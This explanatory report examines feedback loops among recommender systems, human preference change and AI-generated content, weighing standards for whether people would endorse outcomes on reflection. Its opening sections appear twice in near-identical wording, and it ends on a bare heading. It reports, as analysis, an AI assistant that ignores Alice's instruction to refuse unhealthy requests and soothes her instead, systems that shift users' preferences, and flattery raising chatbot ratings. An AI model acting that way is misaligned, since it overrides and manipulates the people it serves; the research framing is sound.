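# Feedback loops between recommender systems, human consumption and AI-generated content

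## The loop and its parts

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks what each person sees by predicting how they will respond. These systems fill the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed soon after, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies made recommender systems central to their products only in the 2010s.

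A recommender system works in a loop. People respond to what it shows them, the company records their responses, and the next version of the system is trained on that record. Generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video after training on large numbers of examples, have changed how the content in this loop is made. Someone who notices that a certain kind of video does well can now use a model to make more at little cost, instead of filming another. If people's tastes also change with what they watch, then the audience, the recommender system and the content are all changing at once, each partly in response to the others.

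### One video, four stages

In a hypothetical example, a man has just uploaded a four-minute video to a large platform. In the video, he restores a rusty axe without talking.

The platform has to decide who will see each video. It cannot score every video for every visit, so a quick step narrows the stock to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model scores those. The score mostly predicts engagement, which is behaviour that the platform records and optimises, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Companies have broader goals, including revenue and users who come back, but an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nobody can trace those goals to a single choice of post, whereas a click or a skip is recorded immediately for every item. Another essay from the Institute describes the motive as commercial, because session length, engagement and return visits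 represent attention that a company can sell to advertisers.

The system predicts engagement from how similar people responded to similar items. People count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things, and videos mainly if the same people have engaged with them. In YouTube's example, a tennis fan who has never played a jazz video may be recommended one because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. The axe video has no viewing history yet, so at first the system relies more on its title and description. Many systems do all this by placing people and items as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where closeness roughly represents how well an item's attributes match a person's tastes, and the calculation doesn't require any understanding of what an axe is.

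A platform usually predicts several kinds of response and adds them up. X, the social network that was once Twitter, released the code for its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The documentation from X (2026) gives the rule:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a share 5 and a block −20. For one viewer, the model predicts a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a share and 0.1% of a block for the axe video, so its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08. For a dance clip, the chances are 8%, 0.2% and 0.2%, so its score is 0.08 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.05, and the axe video ranks higher. If a share counted the same as a like, the dance clip would rank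 slightly higher with the same predictions. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding what to value, which can't be determined from behavioural data.

A viewer, Ines, plays the axe video to the end, and the platform logs four minutes of watch time. The log is weaker evidence about Ines than it looks, because she chose from what was in front of her, and people pay more attention to whatever is near the top. The Institute estimates that a person engages with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. This suggests that the system's inferences about individuals are imprecise, though they are more accurate in the aggregate.

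YouTube's history shows why it matters which behaviour a company records. In 2011 YouTube found that people often clicked on videos without really watching them, so it added watch time to its system the following year. Views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time did not measure whether people valued what they watched. The YouTube engineer who wrote the company's account describes spending some late nights watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and uses a model to predict the ratings of viewers who did not answer.

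Ines's four minutes then become training data. A training program compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions slightly closer to those outcomes. According to the Institute's essay, somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and half are skipped.

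Even so, the record contains nothing about how Ines would have responded to videos she never saw. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) describes this unrepresentative sample of rated items as one of two biases that recommenders introduce into their own data. The other is "preference pollution", an unintended relationship between what the system recommended and the rating a person gives after consuming the item. The record of Ines's responses therefore partly reflects what the system recommended to her earlier.

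Finally, somebody makes more of the same. The man with the axe might see how well his video did and restore a cleaver, a stranger might prompt a video model for a dozen imitations, or a company might train its own generative model on the videos people chose.

A generative model assigns a probability to each possible output, and training raises the probability of outputs like those in the training set and lowers the probability of the rest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of retraining that includes users' choices. The model generates several candidates, a user picks one, and the company trains the next model on the picks, either alone or mixed with reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually human-made.

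Repeated picking can turn a modest preference into a large majority. Suppose a model makes restoration videos and cooking videos equally often, and people see two at a time, drawn at random. When the pair contains one of each, people pick the restoration video 60% of the time. A quarter of all pairs are restoration only and half are mixed, so restoration makes up 25% + (60% of 50%) = 55% of the picks. If the next model reproduces those proportions, it makes restoration videos 55% of the time, and the same choices raise the share to 60% in the following round. By the tenth round it is 89%, although people still pick restoration from mixed pairs only 60% of the time.

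### Three things that can change

The calculation held people fixed while the content changed. In a real loop, three things change: the system's estimate of a person, the person's preferences, and the stock of content. They are easy to confuse because a change in any of them can lead the system to show Ines more restoration videos.

Suppose Ines's nephew borrows her tablet for a weekend and watches nothing but restoration videos. The system's estimate of Ines changes, but her tastes and the videos on the platform do not. Suppose instead that after a few months Ines grows tired of restoration videos but still plays them every evening out of habit. Her preferences have changed, but the log, the estimate and the stock of videos look the same as before. Or suppose that Ines and the system's estimate of her stay the same, but ten thousand creators upload restoration videos because the format is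 doing well. Her feed may fill up with them simply because they make up more of the candidates.

Someone at the platform who saw only the feed would struggle to tell these cases apart, yet they need different responses. Clearing the watch history is enough in the nephew's case, but it does nothing about ten thousand new uploads and doesn't show whether Ines is better or worse off for having changed.

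The case of habit depends on a distinction between behaviour and preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. A click is behaviour, and recommenders infer preference from it, often reasonably. But Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour also shapes preference, because people often come to like something by doing it. A recommender that changes what Ines does in the evening may therefore change what she wants. This report uses "preference shift" for that kind of change, not for revisions to the system's estimate of her preferences.

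## The loop and its parts

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks what each person sees by predicting how that person will respond. These systems fill the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed soon after, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies did not make recommendation central to their products until the 2010s.

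A recommender system works in a loop. People respond to what it shows them, and the company records their responses and trains the next version on that record. Generative models, which are trained on many examples to produce text, images, audio or video, have changed the supply of content. Someone who notices that a certain kind of video does well can now use a model to make more of them cheaply instead of filming another. If people's tastes also change with what they watch, the audience, the recommender system and the content all change at once, each partly in response to the others.

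### One video, four stages

In a hypothetical example, a man has just uploaded a four-minute video to a large platform. It shows him restoring a rusty axe, with no talking.

The platform has to decide who will see each video. It cannot score every video for every visit, so a quick step cuts the stock to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model scores those. The score mostly predicts engagement, meaning behaviour that a platform records and optimises, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Companies have broader goals, including revenue and users who come back, but the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nobody has a good way to connect those goals to a single choice of post. By contrast, the platform gets a click or a skip immediately for every item. According to another essay from the institute, the motive is that session length, engagement and return visits represent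 attention that a company can sell to advertisers.

To predict engagement, the system uses data on how similar people responded to similar items. People count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things, and videos can count as similar if the same people have engaged with them. In YouTube's example, the system may recommend jazz videos to a tennis fan who has never watched any, if other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. The axe video has no viewing history yet, so at first the system relies more on its title and description. Many systems make these predictions without needing to understand what the items are. They represent people and items as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where closeness roughly indicates how well an item's attributes match a person's tastes.

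A platform usually predicts several kinds of response and adds them up. X, the social network that was once Twitter, released the code for its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The documentation from X (2026) gives the rule:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a share 5 and a block −20. For one viewer, the model predicts a 5% chance of a like for the axe video, 1% of a share and 0.1% of a block. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08. A dance clip has chances of 8%, 0.2% and 0.2%, so its score is 0.08 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.05, and the axe video ranks first. If a share counted the same as a like, the dance clip would score slightly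 higher with the same predictions. The weights reflect a decision about what to value, which cannot be derived from behavioural data.

Suppose a user, Ines, watches the axe video to the end, and the platform logs four minutes of watch time. The log is weaker evidence about Ines than it looks, because she chose from what the platform showed her, and people pay more attention to items near the top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The system's predictions are poor for any one person but better in the aggregate.

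YouTube's history shows how much depends on which behaviour a company records. In 2011 the company learned that people did not always watch the videos they clicked on. It added watch time to the system the following year, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people do not always value the time they spend watching. In the company's account, an engineer recalls spending some late nights on random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings of viewers who did not answer.

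Ines's four minutes then become training data. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives those outcomes a slightly higher probability. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos of 20 seconds on average and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

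Even so, the record doesn't show how Ines would have responded to videos she never saw. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) describes two biases that recommenders introduce into their own data. The preference data are unrepresentative, and they contain "preference pollution", an unintended relationship between what the system recommended and the rating a person gives after consuming the item. Some of the apparent information about Ines therefore reflects earlier recommendations.

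Finally, someone makes more videos like the ones people chose. The man who restored an axe sees his viewing figures and restores a cleaver. Someone else prompts a video model for a dozen imitations. Or a company trains its own generative model on the chosen videos.

A generative model assigns a probability to each output it could produce. Retraining raises the probability of outputs like those in the training set and lowers the probability of the rest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a retraining loop that includes users. The model generates several candidates, a user picks one, and the company trains the next model on the picks, either alone or combined with reference data. Reference data comes from outside the loop and is usually made by humans.

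Repeated picking can make one kind of content dominate even if people's tastes stay the same. Suppose a model makes restoration and cooking videos equally often, and people choose between two random videos at a time. When the pair contains one of each, they pick restoration 60% of the time. A quarter of all pairs are restoration only and half are mixed, so restoration makes up 25% + (60% of 50%) = 55% of the picks. If the next model reproduces those proportions, 55% of its videos are restoration. Repeating the process with the same preferences raises the share to 60% in the following round and 89% by the tenth.

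### Three things that can change

The calculation assumed that people stay the same while the content changes. In a real loop, the system's estimate of a person, the person's preferences, and the stock of content all change. They are easy to confuse because all three affect how many restoration videos Ines watches and whether she is glad she watched them.

Suppose Ines's nephew borrows her tablet for a weekend and watches nothing but restoration videos. The system's estimate of Ines changes, but her tastes and the videos on the platform stay the same. Suppose instead that the nephew never visits, and after a few months Ines grows tired of restoration videos but still plays them every evening out of habit. Her preferences have changed, but the log, the estimate and the stock look as they did before. Or suppose that Ines and the system's estimate of her stay the same, but ten thousand creators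 upload restoration videos because the format is doing well. Her feed may fill with them simply because they now make up more of the candidates.

Someone at the platform who saw only her viewing log would struggle to tell these cases apart, yet they call for different responses. Clearing the watch history is enough in the nephew's case, but it does nothing about ten thousand new uploads and doesn't show whether Ines is better or worse off for having changed.

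The case of habit depends on a distinction between behaviour and preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Recommenders infer preferences from behaviour such as clicks, and the inference is often reasonable. But Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour can also change preferences, since people often do something before they come to like it. A recommender that changes what Ines does in the evening may therefore produce a preference shift, a change in what she wants, whether or not its estimate of her changes.

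Many recommenders do not account for changes in people's tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) gives the example of matrix factorisation, a classic method that uses a table of ratings with a row for each person and a column for each item. Nearly all of the table is blank, and the method fills in the blanks from patterns in the known ratings. It assumes that there is one true table, which means that tastes do not change over time. In the paper's mathematical model, recommendations shift people's preferences towards what is recommended, while the algorithm treats those preferences as fixed. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns the population's preferences.

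A recommender system may predict people's choices accurately because it has learned what they wanted, or because their preferences have moved towards what it offered. YouTube tells creators that "the algorithm follows the audience", which describes only the first process. A good prediction score cannot show how much each process contributed.

### Who generates the content

"Generative" has two uses here, one of which involves no new content. A generative recommender generates the codes of items that already exist. Older systems gave each item an arbitrary number, such as "movie #4200", which carried no information about the film. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer practice of semantic IDs, short sequences of codes that reflect an item's content, so that related items can share parts of their codes. A model can then generate the code of the next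 item in a viewing history, much as a language model generates the next word in a sentence.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind in production at YouTube. Its model learns from the videos that users clicked, and the software matches the code sequences that the model generates to real videos among billions. Fewer than 5% of the sequences are invalid. He and colleagues call these hallucinations, although the system only fails to find a video and doesn't invent one. *HASTE* (2026) also describes matching generated codes to items in a catalogue as the last step. A generative recommender therefore belongs to the stage of predicting and ranking. Both generative and older recommenders could work with a catalogue made entirely by humans or entirely by AI.

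AI-generated content can enter a loop in several ways. On an open platform, it mostly passes through human creators, who watch how their work performs, decide what to try next and may use a generative model as a tool. The feedback therefore goes through many separate people with their own aims. A company can also fill a feed with its own model's output and retrain that model on what viewers select, so that it controls both the supply and the ranking. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a customer who uses AI to improve the style of her product review and a platform that generates reviews itself. The platform can use its reviews only as extra training text for the recommender, without showing them to customers, so generated content can affect what a feed recommends even if nobody reads it.

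A chatbot writes a reply for one user instead of ranking items from a catalogue, so it selects and produces content in a single step. The user rates the reply or asks again, and the rating influences later replies. There are no other viewers whose reactions might dilute that user's. If the company also pools ratings to train a shared model, one user's approval affects the replies other users get.

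These differences limit how widely a finding applies. Wei and colleagues study a single generator that retrains on users' picks, which resembles a centrally generated feed. It is less like a platform with millions of creators, because they imitate each other but also get bored, hold out for something better or quit.

### Where the loop settles, and whether people would endorse it

Anyone judging such a loop has to ask whether it settles, and whether people would endorse the place where it settles.

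A loop settles, or converges, if it approaches an equilibrium, which is a state that the next round leaves unchanged. At equilibrium, the model retrains and produces the same mix as before, and people watch it and their preferences stay the same. Researchers can use mathematics and measurement to determine whether a loop converges without judging whether the content is good.

Endorsement on reflection is approval that a person gives, or would give, to an outcome after thinking it over with adequate information. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. People have preferences about their own preferences, as Franklin and colleagues put it. Ines, for example, can watch restoration videos every night and still wish she were someone who didn't. People may also object to how they acquired a preference.

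In a model by Wei and colleagues, when the generator trains only on users' picks, the loop has an equilibrium for every item in the stock. In each equilibrium, the generator produces only that item, and people's preferences have come to match it. An item with enough of a head start, both in the generator's output and in people's preferences, becomes dominant and stays so, which is lock-in. The match between preferences and an item runs from −1 to 1, and it is exactly 1 at every one of these equilibria because preferences have moved to fit whichever item survived. People at the start might have found most of these outcomes dreadful. The model is idealised, since it assumes that tastes drift steadily towards whatever the generator makes, but it is enough to show that a settled loop in which everybody is content does not prove the outcome is good.

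A loop can also be good without settling into an equilibrium. For example, a listener's taste in music may keep changing from year to year, and the listener may be glad that it does.

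## Choosing a standard: what it means to endorse an outcome on reflection

To apply endorsement on reflection to Ines and her restoration videos, an analyst has to decide when she reflects and what information she uses, because her answer may depend on both. She could reflect before she has seen any of the videos, during the months when she watches them nightly, or a year later. She could use the facts she has, or the analyst could try to work out what she would say if she were much better informed.

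### Five candidate standards

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires to do something, such as play another video, from second-order desires about one's own desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt cares more about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

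He describes three addicts. One hates his addiction, struggles against it and always loses. Another takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. A third is delighted to be an addict, and would revive the craving if it began to fade. All three could have identical records of drug use. If Ines plays the videos every night and wishes that she didn't want to, she is like the addict who struggles, and she does not endorse the outcome however many hours she watches.

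This test works well for habits that people dislike, but badly for a system that can change what they like, because the happy addict passes it. In Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug of his own free will and may be fully responsible for doing so, even if someone else deliberately addicted him. Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, not about what is good for people, and he allowed that someone may form second-order volitions on a whim. If a feed changed both what Ines watches and what she wants to want, she would therefore endorse the result in his sense. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Ines faintly wishes she were the sort of person who watches documentaries, that does not show that she is spending her evenings badly.

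Another approach is to ask what a better-informed version of the person would want for them. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of essays by the philosopher Peter Railton, quotes his version. In it, A+ is a person, A, given full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and the question is what A+ would want the ordinary A to want. A+ might want something different for A than for themselves, because the two may need different things. An Ines who knew everything about axes might find the videos dull and still be glad for the real Ines to enjoy them. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues against the view that if a fully rational and fully informed A wants the ordinary A to desire something, that thing is good for A.

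An analyst cannot interview A+, and any guess at the answer may largely reflect the analyst's own tastes. More information may also fail to undo the feed's influence. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) treats instrumental reason as the clearest notion of having reasons to act. In this sense, people have reason to do what advances their ends. Ines can learn that the videos cut into her sleep and weigh this against her other ends. But if the feed has led her to value watching for its own sake, further facts may not change that value.

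Franklin and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that calm, full information and plenty of time are not neutral conditions for finding out what someone wants. Choosing them is itself a preference about preferences, and some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

Reflective equilibrium, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is a method of reasoning, unrelated to the equilibrium of a feedback loop. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and revises either until they fit. Ines might hold that an evening should leave her rested or teach her something, and also think that three hours of videos last Tuesday were fine because she was ill. She can add an exception for illness to the principle, or change her mind about Tuesday. Approval that survives this process deserves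 more trust than a quick star rating, but different starting points can lead to different equilibria. Franklin and colleagues note that people want their ethics to be consistent, yet resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the issue is framed. If most of the examples Ines reasons from reached her through the feed, her reflection starts from the feed's selection.

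The last two standards differ only in timing. Retrospective approval is the person's verdict after the experience, when she knows what it was like but may approve because of what the system did to her. OpenAI proposed a look-back test of this kind for Sora, its video app. Prior approval is her verdict before exposure, when the system could not yet have influenced her on the matter, though she may be ignorant of what she is judging.

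### When the influence produces the approval

The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference has adjusted to the available options by a process that the person neither intended nor noticed. The fox would say sincerely that he didn't want the grapes. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

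The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the argument to poverty and the position of women. A woman who has never had enough food, schooling or legal protection may say she is content because she has learned not to expect them. Nussbaum concluded that a government cannot use reported satisfaction to judge whether its people live well, and proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be.

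A recommender can narrow someone's options and also make her content with what is left. In the model by Wei and colleagues, people's tastes came to match whichever item survived, so they would then give that item top marks in a satisfaction survey, whatever it was. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The company has trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, and in training, soothing people's worries about their health raised satisfaction more than encouraging them to eat well. The assistant therefore ignores her instruction and soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. She would endorse this result if asked, but it would have horrified her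 when she gave the instruction.

Approval after a change is not always suspect. Someone who has learned to enjoy jazz, or has lost a prejudice, also approves of something that her earlier self would have rejected. These cases differ from Alice's in how the change came about. Franklin and colleagues cite an account in which learning and character planning are acceptable ways to change preferences, but subliminal methods are wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This suggests checking whether a person still approves after being told how the change happened. The check is useful but can miss some cases, because someone whose preferences have adapted thoroughly may not mind how they changed.

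### A decision process in which the judge changes

Carroll and colleagues formalize this disagreement between earlier and later selves. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over H steps.

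In an ordinary Markov decision process, one reward function scores everything. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds Θ, a set of cognitive states that the person could be in:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

A cognitive state θ includes everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can have different scores in different cognitive states. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

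For any θ, the value of a policy is the expected sum of the scores that R_θ gives to every step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state:

EU_θ(π) = expected value, under π, of the sum of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) from t = 0 to H − 1

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest EU_θ for every θ that the person could reach. If one policy is best under every θ, the designer can adopt it, even if the person's different selves would disagree about how good it is. Otherwise, the designer has to decide which selves' evaluations count, and the DR-MDP doesn't determine that choice.

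A cognitive state includes more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues informally define a reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce from a person in a given state. Such a technique would also pick up moods, biases and false beliefs, so a change in the cognitive state θ is not always a change in preferences.

The main example is Bob, who can be in a natural state or an influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. In each round, the system can show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. Showing the videos puts him in the influenced state for the next round, and doing nothing returns him to the natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and the videos at −100. In his influenced state, he scores doing nothing at −100 and the videos at 100.

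Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him the videos every time. The first round scores −100, because natural Bob is still doing the scoring, and every later round scores 100. Over two rounds the total is 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three rounds it is 100, against 30, so a system that counts at least three rounds ahead does better by changing him. Five rounds give these totals:

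| Who scores the five rounds | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

Natural Bob does not want the videos even for a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants them even for a future in which he has stopped being one. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

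Someone who thinks that each moment should be judged by the person living it might accept the total of 300 because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a person's scores can be added across time, and that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. Philosophers contest both assumptions. Asking natural Bob to state a larger loss if the stakes are so high would not help either. He could raise his penalty in line with the number of rounds, but influenced Bob could then raise his reward to match, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

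### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each specifying which selves' evaluations count. Their second main test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. The table gives the best policy under each objective, with Bob starting in his natural state and the poet starting with his ambition.

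| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | The reluctant poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show the videos | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show the videos | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Do nothing | Push him into poetry |
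| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a ban on altering how they would have developed | Do nothing | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Leave him alone |

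Real-time scoring matters most for recommender systems. When a company trains a system to maximise total engagement over time, each click comes from the person as they are at that moment, so training is close to real-time scoring. Final scoring gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because it ignores the earlier self's objections. In Bob's case, it favours the conspiracy videos even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues compare final scoring to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which raters judge a reply after reading it, and flattery can raise the rating.

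Initial scoring removes the incentive to change people's preferences so that they will approve of the results, but it can also keep those preferences from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy videos for ever. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the best policy is to influence him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would probably encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Asking people for their preferences again at intervals may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state will ask to stay there.

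The poet example shows that initial scoring does not even prevent influence. The poet's initial self scores the life of a poet highly, so the best policy by that standard is to push him into that life and keep him there, even though he is miserable and no longer wants to be a poet. We can make his real-time scores arbitrarily bad by supposing that he comes to dislike that life more strongly.

Natural shifts scoring is meant to avoid the freeze by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the system. It fails in the poet's case, because the poet would have remained ambitious and idle without the assistant. It also gives no credit for helping people develop further than they would have on their own, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. And it requires a definition of "without the system", since a feed always has to show something. In an example about clickbait,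 Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing, because a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show it by default, but they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Constrained real-time scoring bans all influence. It handles Bob and the poet acceptably, but in most of the examples it permits the system only to do nothing. A myopic system, which counts only the next response, cannot plan a campaign to convert Bob, but it will serve clickbait if that gets the next click. It also loses abilities that need planning. Lengthening or shortening the optimisation horizon removes some incentives and creates others. Privileged scoring works if the designer has picked the right self, but the designer has no neutral way to pick, and pursuing one self's goals can turn the person into someone else, as happens to the poet.

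ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every self the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making another worse off. If every possible Ines would prefer accurate captions on her videos, the platform can add them. No policy that changes natural Bob passes, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only π_noop passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system.

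They do not think that a cleverer ninth objective would solve the problem, and they argue this with the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and objects. The actions, scores and transitions are identical to Bob's, but many people would trust Diana's later self over her earlier one, and Bob's earlier self over his later one. If that is right, a designer who applies one general formula to both cases will get at least one of them wrong, because the formula uses only the numbers. A real feed produces many cases like these, since any selection of videos may move people towards some hobbies or politics and away from others.

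The examples are tiny and invented, and Carroll and colleagues use their own judgement to label the policies as desirable or undesirable. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every possible self and how each one arises. A company would have to estimate both, but the dilemma would remain even if its estimates were perfect.

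### The charge of paternalism

Defenders of revealed choice, the view that people's choices show what they prefer, can object to all of these standards. They can argue that Ines is an adult who chose to press play, and that an analyst who says she would not endorse her evenings on reflection is replacing her judgement with a theory about what a better version of her would want. People who make such judgements for others have often been wrong.

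Clicks need interpretation too. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result that an observer cannot work out both what someone prefers and how rational they are from their behaviour without making normative assumptions. A person who loses at chess might be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Reading every click as a preference assumes that people click rationally, and that assumption also needs to be justified.

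Respecting a user's choices also doesn't settle which one to follow when they conflict. Alice chose to have her assistant refuse unhealthy requests, and later she chose to order fast food. Natural Bob would choose one feed, and influenced Bob would choose another. If the company always follows the latest choice, it favours whoever last influenced the user. The company also can't avoid influencing Ines, since it must put some video at the top of her screen.

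Still, the objection is right that the reflective self has no automatic claim to be the real one. Franklin and colleagues cite research that found people's emotional decisions more consistent than their unemotional ones. People may approve of documentaries in a survey because approving takes no effort, and be right to watch the axe. Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone that the trainer doesn't know about. This danger is greatest with the privileged and full-information standards, because the person who is supposed to give the verdict does not exist and the analyst has to supply it.

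As a compromise, some defenders of nudging, who call their position libertarian paternalism, allow influence that avoids coercion and material incentives and guides people by their own goals without changing those goals. This is sensible when the goals are stable. A feedback loop may already have changed them, so applying this standard to Ines still requires deciding whether her own goals are those she had in January or those she has in June.

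The objection should therefore limit how analysts use a standard, and it gives them good reason to prefer verdicts from real people. A finding that Ines does not endorse her evenings might justify asking her what she wants, or giving her a control that makes her earlier decision easier to keep and easy to revoke, but it does not justify taking the videos away.

### What an analyst should report

An analyst should set these results next to the consumption figures, for the same people and the same content, without averaging them:

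- the verdict before exposure, recorded at the time, because people's memories of their earlier views may have changed with their tastes;
- the current verdict on the desire itself, meaning whether people want to want what they are watching;
- the retrospective verdict, after enough time for the novelty to wear off;
- the verdict on the process, after an explanation of how the system chose the content and what it may have changed.

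The analyst needs the verdict on the process because someone can like a result and object to how it came about. The DR-MDP omits this verdict because its reward functions score actions and events and cannot directly score the change from one self to another. Surveys can collect all four verdicts, though imperfectly. Full information and reflective equilibrium are better treated as ways to improve the survey questions than as separate measurements. The analyst can give people the relevant facts, ask about particular evenings as well as general principles, and let them revise their answers.

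If all four verdicts are favourable, that is good evidence of endorsement, as long as people had tolerable alternatives and years of similar feeds had not already shaped their verdict before exposure. If all four are unfavourable and people keep watching, they resemble Frankfurt's struggling addict, and high engagement should not count in the system's favour.

When people approve of an outcome beforehand but regret it later, as the poet would, their earlier approval does not justify carrying on. They probably misjudged what the experience would be like or have since changed, and either way they now want something else.

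The hardest result to interpret is when people disapprove beforehand and approve afterwards, because this fits both Bob's case and Diana's. The analyst should then rely most on people's verdict on the process and on any comparison with similar people who did not see the content. If people understood what was happening, could easily have stopped and still approve once they know how it worked, the analyst can reasonably treat the change as learning. If the change depended on their not noticing it, their later approval should not count as evidence for the system. If neither description clearly fits, the analyst should report the outcome as ambiguous, and whoever makes the decision should state whose verdict prevailed and why.

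## Measuring the gap between what people consume and what they endorse

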